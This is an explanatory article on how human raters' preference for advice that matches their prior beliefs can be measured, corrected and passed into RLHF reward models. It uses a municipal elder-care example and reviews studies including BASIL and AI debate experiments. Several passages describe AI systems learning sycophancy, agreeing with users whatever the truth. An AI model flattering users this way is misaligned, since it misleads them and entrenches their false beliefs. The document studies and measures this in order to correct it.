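# Measuring the prior-agreement bias that remains after correction

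## What is prior-agreement bias, and what counts as correcting it?

Prior-agreement bias is the tendency of people who judge advice to rate it higher because it agrees with what they already believed. Psychologists have measured it since the 1970s. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems partly on people's scores or comparisons of answers, which makes the highly rated kinds of answer more common. If raters reward agreement, a system can get good ratings by agreeing with people, whether or not they are right. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) defines it as a tendency to answer in line with what the user believes or seems to believe, often by sacrificing truth. In experiments the paper reviews, people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were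 more willing to seek more of them.

Many procedures now exist for removing the bias, either from the ratings or from the systems trained on them. To judge whether a procedure worked, we need to define the bias it was supposed to remove.

### An official and some memos

Suppose a municipal official must decide whether to contract out elder care to a private company. The official thinks the municipality should provide such services itself. An AI system writes memos on the question, and the official scores each memo from 0 to 10 for the quality of its advice.

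The official's belief in public provision before reading any memo is the *prior*. A memo that recommends keeping the service public is *congenial* to this official, and one that recommends contracting out is *uncongenial*. The same memos swap labels for a colleague with the opposite view. If two memos are equally good and the official gives the congenial one a 9 and the uncongenial one a 7, the 2-point gap is the *agreement effect*.

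Some of that gap may be reasonable. A person with good grounds for a belief has some reason to doubt a memo that contradicts it, and Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that even people who move further apart after reading the same evidence may have evaluated it without bias. Prior-agreement bias is only the part of the agreement effect that the task does not justify. A *correction* is any procedure meant to remove that part, and whatever remains afterwards is *residual bias*. A correction can also lead to *overcorrection*, as when the official, after a warning about favouritism, gives the congenial memo a 5 and the equally good uncongenial one a 7.

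### Where the idea comes from

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the experiment that much of the later work builds on. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Every participant read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not, and rated how well each had been done on a scale from −8 to 8. The researchers varied which research method went with which finding. On average, supporters gave the pro-deterrence study 1.5 and the other −1.6, while opponents gave the pro-deterrence study −2.1 and the other −0.3 (as reprinted in Guess and Coppock, 2020).

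Both groups read the same two studies, which makes the agreement effect easy to extract. If one study really was better, that would push both groups' ratings in the same direction, and it cancels when one averages the supporters' gap of 3.1 with the opponents' gap of 1.8. The agreement effect comes out at about 2.5 points. (The supporters' larger gap has two possible explanations, which these numbers cannot separate: everyone may have found the pro-deterrence study slightly better, or supporters may have been the more partial group.)

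The same calculation gives about 3 points for Guess and Coppock's 2014 online repeat of the exercise, which had 118 participants. Guess and Coppock reject the 1979 study's other claim, that mixed evidence drives the two camps further apart, because the original had no control condition. In their own larger experiment, which randomly assigned different amounts of evidence, both camps moved in the direction of the evidence they received. They also point out that people can rate a study as poor and still shift towards its conclusion. The agreement effect is therefore established for ratings, which are what matter for AI training, but less securely for what people end up believing.

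Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, later found the same pattern for arguments about affirmative action and gun control. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, looked into how the pattern arises and found that people spend longer on arguments against their beliefs and work harder at refuting them. An official who does this may well find real flaws in the contracting-out memo, but the comparison is unfair because the other memo never got the same inspection.

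The same line of research also produced attempts to correct the bias. *Considering the opposite* reports two experiments in which prompting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced the bias more than instructing them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

### A simple model of a rating

A one-line model is enough to say what a correction should change:

rating = *a* × quality + *b* × agreement + noise

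Quality is how good the memo is on its merits. Agreement is 1 for a congenial memo and 0 for an uncongenial one. *a* is how strongly the rating responds to quality, *b* is how much agreement adds to the rating, and noise covers everything else, such as haste or a misread scale. Adding a constant would not change any comparison between memos. The official above has *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. For simplicity, assume that nothing in the task justifies this increase for agreement, so all of *b* is bias.

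The table gives four invented memos and the average rating each would receive under five settings of the model.

| Memo | Quality | Before correction (*a* = 1, *b* = 2) | Successful correction (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) | Everything halved (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 1) | Random ratings (*a* = 0, *b* = 0) | Overcorrection (*a* = 1, *b* = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, keep public | 7 | 9 | 7 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
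| Sound, contract out | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 5 | 7 |
| Weaker, keep public | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Weaker, contract out | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Before correction, the official scores the weaker memo for public provision above the sound memo for contracting out, 8 to 7. The sound memo is better by 1 point of quality, but agreement is worth 2 points to this official. A successful correction puts the two memos in the right order. Reducing *b* only to 0.5 would also do that here, but the remaining bias would still reverse a pair closer in quality.

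In the column where everything halves, the premium drops from 2 points to 1, perhaps because the new rating form made the official reluctant to use the ends of the scale. A study that measured only the premium would report that the correction removed half the bias. Yet the weaker congenial memo is still rated higher, 4 to 3.5, and every other pair also keeps its order, because the order depends on the ratio of *b* to *a*, which has not changed.

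In the extreme case, a correction could replace the official's scores with random ratings. This would reduce *b* to exactly zero, a perfect correction by that measure alone, but it would make the ratings worse. There are four ways to pair a sound memo with a weaker one and, leaving noise aside, the biased official picks the sound memo in three of them. Random ratings would rank the sound memo higher only half the time.

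Real rating data contain some of this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and finds identical items with very different scores. In some cases the chatbot had merely repeated the user's prompt word for word, an obvious failure, and one of these answers received both a 91 and a 50. A correction that makes the rating task longer or more confusing could plausibly add more of this inconsistency.

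A correction therefore has to bring the unjustified part of *b* to zero without lowering *a* or obscuring it with extra noise. Checking the effect on *a* requires a measure of quality that does not come from the raters under test.

### From ratings to a trained system

AI systems usually learn from ratings indirectly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score so that differences in score reproduce the raters' choices. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two scores. If the official's choices followed this rule with the ratings in the table as scores, the sound contracting-out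 memo would beat the weaker congenial one only 27% of the time, against 73% without the bias. The reward model learns to reproduce the 27%, because the comparisons contain no sign that the official's taste for agreement is a mistake. Developers then train the system's *policy*, the probabilities with which it gives different answers, to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The system's next memos for this official will lean towards public provision, and stronger training can make them lean further.

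### Two routes to the same fault

In the example so far, the official both asks for the memos and rates them. Often the user and the rater are different people, and then "agreement" could mean two things. A rater may favour answers that match the rater's own belief. Or a rater may favour answers that match whatever the user said, even without sharing the user's view, because such answers seem more supportive or spare the user embarrassment. Shapira and colleagues distinguish the two and call the first self-agreement. In the rating model, *b* × agreement becomes two terms, one for the rater's belief and one for the user's. When the rater is the user, the terms coincide and no analysis of the ratings alone can separate them.

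The routes can lead to different systems. If independent raters judge the memos, most of them favour public provision, and they reward only agreement with their own belief, the system learns to recommend public provision to everybody, including officials who would rather contract out. If the raters instead reward agreement with the user's belief, the system tells each official what that official already thinks. Data from both sides of the debate do not prevent this because, as Shapira and colleagues note, the bias can favour opposite stances on one topic depending on who asks. They conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic systems when the same people write the prompts and label the answers, since self-agreement then adds to the problem.

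There is some evidence for each route. For the first, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews research on how labels depend on the people who supply them, including a finding that annotators' beliefs influence which language they label as toxic. The best-known early work on the second is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public set of human preference data, had GPT-4 describe each pair on 23 features, and fitted a regression to predict which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also raised preference. The regression is in effect a larger version of the rating model, with both *a* and *b* positive. No single feature changed the probability of preference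 by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also had crowdworkers choose between an answer that corrected a user's misconception and one that convincingly endorsed it. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Some of them probably believed the false answer, because they could not look anything up and the researchers had selected each endorsing answer for persuasiveness from 4,096 attempts. Choosing it for that reason would reflect a low *a* rather than a taste for agreement with the user (a high *b*).

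A newer study suggests that the bias is less uniform than early work indicated. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score how far answers agreed with the user in three preference datasets. It subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the less agreeable from the share in which it was the more agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. Part of each raw difference is deserved, because a user who is right should get an answer that agrees. Cases where the user was wrong are therefore more telling. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment.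 So *b* is not a fixed property of human raters, and a correction that works on one pool of raters may have little to remove in another.

The hh-rlhf figures also don't separate the two routes. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, its crowdworkers had to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves, so they had to take the user's point of view while keeping their own.

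### The main families of correction

Proposed corrections intervene at different points between the rater's first look at a memo and the finished system. Most belong to one of five families:

- *Hiding the conclusion*: the official rates the memo's evidence and reasoning before learning what it recommends.
- *Balancing raters with opposed views*: equal numbers of officials who favour public provision and officials who favour contracting out rate each memo, and the organisers average the scores.
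- *Adjusting for measured priors*: the organisers ask raters what they believe before showing them any memo, estimate the premium for agreement statistically and subtract it.
- *Structured debate*: two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions in front of the rater, who then judges between them.
- *Editing or retraining the reward model*: developers leave the ratings as they are and change the scores that training uses, for instance with the penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive for answers that endorse a user's false belief.

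## Is every preference for agreeable advice a bias?

The elder-care example assumed that the official had no good reason to give extra points to memos that matched their beliefs. Real evaluators often have good grounds for their beliefs, and in those cases a correction that removed the whole agreement effect would also remove some good judgment.

### A worked example

Suppose the memos now answer a factual question, such as whether contracting out will cost the municipality more over five years. The official is 80% confident that it will, and beliefs that this official holds with 80% confidence do turn out true 80% of the time. The memo writer gets such questions right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true, and does not know what the official thinks. Over 100 questions of this kind, the expected results are:

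| | Memo is right | Memo is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo agrees with the official | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Memo contradicts the official | 14 | 24 | 38 |

A congenial memo is right 56 times out of 62 (90%), and an uncongenial one is right 14 times out of 38 (37%). So an impartial official should consider a congenial memo 53 percentage points more likely to be correct.

The table follows from Bayes' theorem. The official's belief starts at odds of 4 to 1. This writer is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely to reach a conclusion if it is true as if it is false. A congenial memo therefore multiplies the odds by 7/3, to 9.3 to 1 (90%), and an uncongenial memo divides them by 7/3, to 1.7 to 1 (63%). The official still learns from memos that disagree. A second uncongenial memo, from an independent writer, would lower the official's confidence to 42%, and the official should then favor the opposite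 conclusion.

Forcing the gap to zero would reduce accuracy. An official who accepted every memo would be right 70 times in 100, compared with 80 for one who chose the more probable answer after reading each memo.

The justified gap varies a lot, so there is no standard allowance for agreement to subtract from everybody's ratings. An official with no opinion either way should show no gap. If the writer were right 95% of the time, the two figures would be 99% and 83%, a gap of only 16 points.

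The calculation also assumes that the official's confidence is well calibrated and that the memo's writer isn't trying to please the official, and either assumption can easily fail. If beliefs the official holds with 80% confidence turn out to be true only half the time, congenial and uncongenial memos are equally likely to be right, and the 53-point gap is a mistake even though it follows correctly from what the official believes. If the writer knows the official's opinion and wants to please, the memo's agreement with that opinion is no evidence that it is right.

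### How far the defence goes

Koehler (1993) found in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* that scientists gave higher quality ratings to research reports that agreed with what they already believed. Koehler argued that a Bayesian analysis might justify this pattern.

*What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) supports that argument with a stricter definition of bias. Under this definition, an interesting bias must deviate systematically from accuracy across a broad range of cases, and some available procedure must do better. The official's 53-point gap does not qualify, because ignoring the prior is less accurate. Hahn and Harris also reject the common intuition that a fair person must find equally strong evidence for and against a belief equally persuasive. Most evidence reaches people as somebody's report, and a surprising report is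 a reason to doubt its source.

Suppose that half of all memo writers are careful and right 90% of the time, while the other half guess and are right 50% of the time, so the average is still 70%. After reading a congenial conclusion, the official should raise the chance that the writer was careful from 50% to 60%. After an uncongenial one, the official should lower it to 34%. So a rating of the writer's competence can also show a rational agreement effect. In a simulation that Hahn and Harris describe, most agents who judged sources this way converged on the truth, but a minority ended up believing something false and distrusting everyone who disagreed.

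*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) extends the defence to people who read the same evidence and whose beliefs then move further apart. Its simplest example is an unfinished chess game. Alice and Bob both see that white is winning, but Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

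They build a similar account of the 1979 death penalty experiment. Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters murder, Bob is 80% confident that it does not, and each thinks most experts disagree with them. Both assume that studies usually find the truth when the expert consensus is right, and that researcher bias makes either result equally likely when it is wrong. Two conflicting studies then suggest that the consensus is wrong, so Alice and Bob each become more confident in their own view. With the probabilities in the paper, Alice's belief in deterrence rises from 80% to 88% and Bob's falls from 20% to 12%.

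This shows only that such a result can be rational. Jern and colleagues say they do not claim that the participants reasoned this way. When they drew the probabilities in their models at random, beliefs diverged in 4.8% to 11.7% of simulations, depending on the set-up.

This defence can also excuse only a limited amount of drift. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that standard Bayesian assumptions require people's current opinion to match their best estimate of their own future rational opinion, so they cannot rationally expect the next batch of evidence to raise their confidence on average. (Dorst does think that predictable polarization can be rational, but has to reject the standard assumptions to argue it.) The official in the worked example meets this requirement. Of 100 memos, 62 raise the official's confidence to 90% and 38 lower it to 63%, so the average is still 80%. If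 a well-calibrated evaluator's confidence rises on average over many questions, it has drifted further than Bayesian updating allows.

### Counting the prior twice

The main reply to the rational defence is that evaluators may use the same prior twice, first to judge the evidence and then to decide what to believe in light of it.

Suppose the official is 80% confident in a view, reads a memo that contradicts it, and correctly works out that the memo has a 37% chance of being right. The official's confidence should fall to 63%. Instead, the official treats 37% as the writer's track record and updates again from 80%. Because a source that is usually wrong is evidence against whatever it asserts, the official's confidence rises to 87%. This counts the prior twice, since it was already used to calculate the 37%.

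Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, describes a cruder version. A dogmatist reasons that if a belief is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, and so ignores all such evidence. Kelly objects that the dogmatist's final belief can then depend on the order in which the dogmatist consults two equally reliable authorities. The Bayesian official does not have this problem, because one memo on each side leaves the official at 80% whichever comes first.

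Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) formally model the double-counting argument in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*. People receive a stream of signals about which of two states, A or B, is true. Some signals are clear and match the truth two times in three. Others are ambiguous and carry no information, but people interpret each one as favouring whichever state they currently think more likely, and remember only the interpretation.

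In their example, two people start with 75% and 25% confidence in A and see the same sequence of signals. Its first part contains three clear signals for A, one for B and three ambiguous ones. After this part, the first person is 99% confident in A and the second only 14%. Had they ignored the ambiguous signals, as they should have, they would have reached 92% and 57%, so the second person would have come to favor A instead of becoming surer of B.

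This doesn't refute the 90% and 37% figures, which use the prior once, but someone has to keep track of where the prior has been used. If several officials share a prior because they read the same newspaper article, and each builds it into a score, anyone who treats their scores as independent evidence will count that article several times.

### Three questions with different targets

How much agreement effect is reasonable depends on what the evaluator has to judge. Three questions about the same memo have quite different targets.

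| Question for the official | What the prior can properly contribute | Justified agreement effect |
|---|---|---|
| What does this cost table show? | Nothing, since the answer is in the table | Zero |
| Is this reasoning sound? | A weak hint about flaws the official may have missed | Near zero |
| Is this conclusion true? | Whatever else the official knows about the subject | The Bayesian amount (53 points in the example) |

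The first target is the simplest. If a table lists lower costs in nine of twelve municipalities after they contracted out, the official's beliefs don't change what the table contains. The official may suspect that the figures are wrong, but whether they are accurate is a separate question.

The target for reasoning is a little above zero because people cannot check everything. In the example of the careful and guessing writers, before looking at the reasoning, the official should put the chance of a careful writer at 60% for a congenial memo and 34% for an uncongenial one. If careful work passes the official's check 95% of the time and guesswork 10%, these figures rise to 93% and 83% when both memos pass. With a better check, which careful work passes 99% of the time and guesswork 1%, they rise to 99% and 98%, so the gap due to the official's prior shrinks as the official can verify more.

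This assumes the official checks both memos equally well. Kelly cites evidence that people are significantly better at spotting a fallacy, even a formal one, when they disbelieve the argument's conclusion, and any gap caused by such uneven checking is bias.

Separating these questions changes how existing experiments should be read. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman had 94 people state what they expected a study to find and then read a report of it. People whose expectations were confirmed rated the study's methodology more highly and its findings as more obvious. The difference in obviousness ratings is reasonable, since a finding is more obvious to someone who expected it. The difference in methodology ratings is harder to defend. Koehler found larger agreement effects for general judgments, such as overall methodological quality,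 than for specific ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate.

Fryer and colleagues asked something close to the first question. More than 600 people read summaries of real research on climate change and the death penalty, and rated on a 16-point scale whether each summary was evidence for or against the claim at issue. Moving from one extreme of prior belief to the other shifted the interpretation by 0.8 standard deviations. A shift that large seems hard to justify, although Fryer and colleagues concede that no experiment can strictly rule out Bayesian updating, because some set of background beliefs could always make the behaviour rational. This is a good reason to test corrections on questions of the first kind wherever possible, since their target is zero whatever the evaluator was assuming.

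Rating "the quality of this advice" from 0 to 10 mixes all three questions, so the measure has no definite target. If officials instead give the probability that each memo is right, the bias is the observed gap between their answers minus the Bayesian gap. An official in the worked example who answers 95% and 25% has a gap of 70 points, of which 17 are bias. If the official answers 75% and 65% after a correction, a study with a target of zero would count the remaining 10 points as bias. But the Bayesian gap is 53 points, so the official is now ignoring most of a good reason to tell the memos apart.

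### Measuring excess agreement with BASIL

An invented example can specify the prior and the writer's accuracy, but with real evaluators, researchers have to measure them. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models by asking the models directly. It measures deference to the user's belief, not human raters' preference for their own views. Researchers could put the same questions to human evaluators.

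The procedure starts with a claim X, for example that a character in a short story acted immorally, and a piece of evidence E. The researchers ask the model how probable X is, how probable E would be if X were true, and how probable E would be if X were false. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the model ought to assign to X after learning E:

P\*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) P(not X)]

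Next they ask the model for that probability directly, in three conditions. The *abstract* condition mentions no opinion. The *third-party* condition adds that a named person, with no stated expertise, believes X. The *user* condition replaces the name with "I". An opinion is some evidence, so a model may reasonably adjust its probability a little in response. The third-party condition estimates that reasonable adjustment, somewhat like a placebo stance, and they count any further shift in the user condition as sycophancy.

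BASIL reports shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A shift of 0.1 raises a probability of 50% to about 52%, and a shift of 1 raises it to 73%. The table shows some results from asking each model once. The last two rows are retrained versions of the smallest model.

| Model | Abstract to third party | Third party to user | Abstract to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.152 |
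| GPT-4o-mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.398 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | −0.042 | 1.163 | 1.161 |
| The same Llama after BayesSFT | 0.657 | 0.120 | 0.776 |
| The same Llama after BayesDPO | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.696 |

All six of the study's original models moved significantly further for the user than for a third party. The size of this extra shift varied greatly between models and also depended on how the question was asked. When the researchers sampled several answers from each model, the small Llama's extra shift fell from 1.163 to 0.350. These are small or older models, so the figures are more useful for showing how the method behaves than for judging current systems.

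Atwell and colleagues also measured whether the user's opinion moved models away from P\*. It did when a model's answer was already too high, but it moved the model closer when the answer was too low. This is almost a matter of arithmetic, since the opinion pushed answers upward. A model can therefore become more accurate by becoming more sycophantic, which complicates checking a correction. Across all cases, the average change in error ranged from a small decrease to a small increase.

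P\* has two weaknesses as a benchmark. It comes from the model's own probabilities, so a model with absurd but consistent beliefs would score perfectly. It also includes the evidence E but gives the user's opinion no weight, so it could count a model as wrong for giving deserved weight to the opinion of a user who knows the situation well. The comparison with a third party handles this second problem better, but it assumes that the user and the stranger are equally well informed. It may also subtract too much, since Atwell and colleagues expected some sycophancy even in the third-party condition, where mentioning only one person's opinion may hint that the user shares it.

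The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to judging corrections. BayesSFT trains a model on its own most nearly Bayesian answers, and BayesDPO trains it to prefer the more Bayesian of two answers. BayesSFT cut the extra shift for the user by about 90%, but much of that apparent success came from the retrained model also shifting a lot for a named stranger, which it had not done before. Its total shift fell by only a third, and with several samples per question the total shift rose from 0.505 to 0.774. BayesDPO reduced both the total shift and the extra shift for the user under either way of asking.

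### Why a fair evaluator can still teach flattery

Suppose a correction works perfectly, so the official is now a fair evaluator who gives congenial memos the 90% they deserve and uncongenial memos their 37%. Developers then use these ratings to train the system that writes the memos.

If the official's opinion appears in the request, or if past ratings reveal it, the system can learn that agreeing is worth 53 points whatever the truth is. Asking the official to compare memos does not help, because two equally good memos with opposite conclusions cancel out and leave the official's confidence at 80%. A rational official who must pick the memo more likely to be right will therefore always choose the one that agrees with their opinion. A reward model cannot distinguish these choices from favouritism.

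The official's calculation assumed a writer who did not know the official's opinion, so it no longer holds once the system always agrees. Memos that agree with the official are now right 80% of the time, as often as the official would be without them. An official who has not noticed the change will still give each one a 90% chance of being right, and three in a row on one question will raise the official's confidence to 98%. On the 20 questions in 100 where the official is mistaken, the original writer would have given a warning 14 times, while the new system never gives one.

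Batista and Griffiths prove a more general version of this result. If an AI system picks its examples to fit a user's current hypothesis, and the user takes them for an unbiased sample, even a perfectly Bayesian user becomes more certain without getting any closer to the truth. They tested this with 557 people who tried to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Among those who gave a final answer, 29.5% found the rule when the chatbot showed random sets that obeyed it, compared with 5.9% when they used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot.

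So a fair evaluator and a training signal can have different targets. When judging whether a conclusion is true, the official should show a 53-point gap, but a system trained on that gap learns to flatter, so the tolerance margin for training may have to be far smaller. Developers can avoid part of this conflict by asking raters what a table shows or whether a step follows, because even a perfectly rational rater would rely little or not at all on their prior to answer those questions.

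## What do questions with known or later-known answers reveal?

The fair gaps calculated so far depended on how often the official and the memo writer are right. Researchers can observe this directly with known-answer items. They pick questions whose answers are already on record, such as whether home-care costs in a particular town rose after it contracted out the service, and put them to evaluators who don't know the answers. Each piece of advice can then be classified both as right or wrong and as congenial or uncongenial, which gives four cells.

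| | Congenial advice | Uncongenial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | Accepting it keeps a right belief | Accepting it corrects a wrong belief |
| Wrong advice | Accepting it keeps a wrong belief | Accepting it replaces a right belief with a wrong one |

The basic measure is the *acceptance gap*, the share of congenial advice that evaluators accept minus the share of uncongenial advice they accept. Researchers should calculate it separately for right and wrong advice, because a pooled gap can be large without any bias. In the earlier example, congenial memos were right 90% of the time and uncongenial ones 37% of the time. An official who accepted every right memo and rejected every wrong one would have a pooled gap of 53 points, but no gap among right memos or among wrong ones.

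Real evaluators cannot spot every right memo, so they must rely partly on their prior. Someone who learned nothing from the advice would do best to keep every first answer, which would produce a gap of 100 points in both rows. An acceptance gap therefore measures how much final answers depend on the prior, and only some of that dependence is bias.

Researchers can also count changes of mind, which are *helpful* when they go from wrong to right and *harmful* when they go from right to wrong, and compare the accuracy of groups that started with different priors. (They can calculate acceptance gaps for reward models too, using scores in place of people's answers.)

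### A single consultant on COVID-19 claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to fill in all four cells. The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and ended up with 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The judges assessed claims from a pool of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

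For each claim, a judge answered true or false, gave a confidence rating, and then spent three rounds with GPT-4o before answering again. In *consultancy* sessions, one copy of the model argued for a randomly chosen side, and the judge could question it. In *debate* sessions, two copies argued opposite sides. The study has 448 usable sessions of each kind.

Advice counts as congenial here if the consultant argued for the judge's own first answer on that claim. A judge's general outlook is a poor substitute for that first answer, because it barely predicted whether the judge was right. Before the consultancy sessions, mainstream judges answered 63.4% of claims correctly and sceptics 59.3%.

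Rahman and colleagues report accuracy before and after each session. The acceptance rates below are calculated from those figures. For example, if the consultant was wrong and the judge ended up wrong, the judge had accepted the advice.

| Consultant's advice | All judges | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and congenial | 89.6% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| Right and uncongenial | 74.7% | 77.5% | 72.1% |
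| Wrong and congenial | 81.1% | 90.7% | 72.3% |
| Wrong and uncongenial | 50.7% | 60.5% | 39.1% |

The acceptance gap is 15 points for right advice and 30 points for wrong advice. Judges were also better at telling right advice from wrong when the advice was uncongenial. They then accepted right advice 24 points more often than wrong advice, compared with 8.5 points when the advice was congenial. This fits Edwards and Smith's finding that people examine arguments against their beliefs more thoroughly.

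The two groups had similar gaps (14 and 30 points for mainstream judges, 16 and 33 for sceptics), but consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% and raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. The mainstream judges were easier to persuade. They accepted 71% of all wrong advice, congenial or not, while the sceptics accepted 53%. Looking only at accuracy by prior group could wrongly suggest that the mainstream judges were more biased towards their own answers.

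Across the whole sample, judges accepted uncongenial advice too often. It was right only 37% of the time, but they accepted it 60% of the time. They would have scored 61.4% instead of 60.0% if they had ignored the consultant. A correction that made these judges more open to uncongenial advice, whether it was right or wrong, would have narrowed the acceptance gap but made them less accurate.

### Debate made judges more accurate and more attached to their first answers

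A debate always includes one congenial and one uncongenial argument, so its sessions do not divide into the same four cells, but changes of mind still allow a comparison. The last three rows of this table are calculations from the published figures for mainstream judges.

| Mainstream judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Right at the end | 55.9% | 71.1% |
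| Right at the end, among those right at first | 64% | 87% |
| Right at the end, among those wrong at first | 42% | 43% |
| Difference between the last two rows | 22 points | 43 points |

Judges' final answers were 15 percentage points more accurate after debates than after consultancies, almost entirely because judges switched from right answers to wrong ones less often. This happened in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Judges who started out wrong were hardly more likely to switch to the right answer after a debate than after a consultancy.

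As a result, final answers depended about twice as much on first answers under debate as under consultancy. The sceptics show a weaker version of the same pattern, with a difference of 37 points under debate and 26 under consultancy. Researchers who judged correction by how much it reduced the prior's influence would choose consultancy, although that reduction came largely because people abandoned right answers. Researchers who looked only at accuracy would choose debate and might not notice that more than half of the wrong first answers did not change.

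The comparison is weaker than the number of sessions suggests, because Rahman and colleagues did not randomly assign judges to the two methods. All 68 judges did consultancy first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. First answers were right 63.2% of the time before debates and 61.4% before consultancies, so the selected judges knew little more about the claims. But they had more practice, and careful people may be harder to talk out of a right answer. Among sceptics, debate's 4.7-point lead in final accuracy was also too small to rule out chance.

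The judges' confidence followed the same pattern as their accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of real participants and had it judge the same kinds of session. After debates in which the debaters knew these details, it was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona.

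### A second experiment, and a misleading average

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They collected 507 human judgments, one per person, so nobody carried over habits from earlier sessions. They also collected more than 75,000 judgments from AI models.

The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. Their choice sorted them into judges with a true prior and judges with a false prior. Next, they chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research into them and gave up. They then read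 a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy, and answered again.

The table shows accuracy before and after. The AI judge is Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers instructed to hold either the true or the false general belief.

| Judge and method | True prior | False prior | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 60.4% → 58.3% | 37.5% → 34.4% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
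| People, debate | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 92.0% → 75.0% | 11.0% → 21.0% | 51.5% → 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate, then a related question | 88.9% → 96.5% | 14.6% → 5.6% | 51.8% → 51.0% |

Debate raised human judges' average accuracy by 16 points, a statistically significant change. Most of the gain came from judges with a false prior, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. That gain alone is poor evidence that debate helps, since those judges would have reached 50% by tossing a coin. The result is convincing because judges with a true prior also improved, from 62% to 70%, whereas coin tosses would have lowered their accuracy to 50%.

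Changes of mind tell the two methods apart in the same way. After a debate, 35% of people with a wrong first answer changed it, compared with 11% of people with a right one. After a consultancy the figures were 41% and 44%, so the consultant unsettled right and wrong answers about equally. (These rates are calculations from the published reversals.)

They also reproduce the surprising pattern in the COVID-19 data. After a debate, people who started out right were 54 percentage points more likely to finish right than people who started out wrong, compared with only 15 points after a consultancy. The samples are small (92 people in debate and 80 in consultancy), and the final accuracy of 57.6% is close enough to 50% that guessing could explain it. The improvement from the starting point is better established than the final accuracy.

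Carro and colleagues then combined judges into groups of three by majority vote, which raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Voting did not cancel out priors that group members shared. After the debate, groups were right 83.3% of the time when most members had a true prior and 41.7% of the time when most had a false one. This 42-point gap is larger than the 26-point gap for the individual judges in the table. Anyone who hopes to correct bias by averaging raters therefore has to balance the raters' priors first. Discussing the question made people more confident but barely changed their accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

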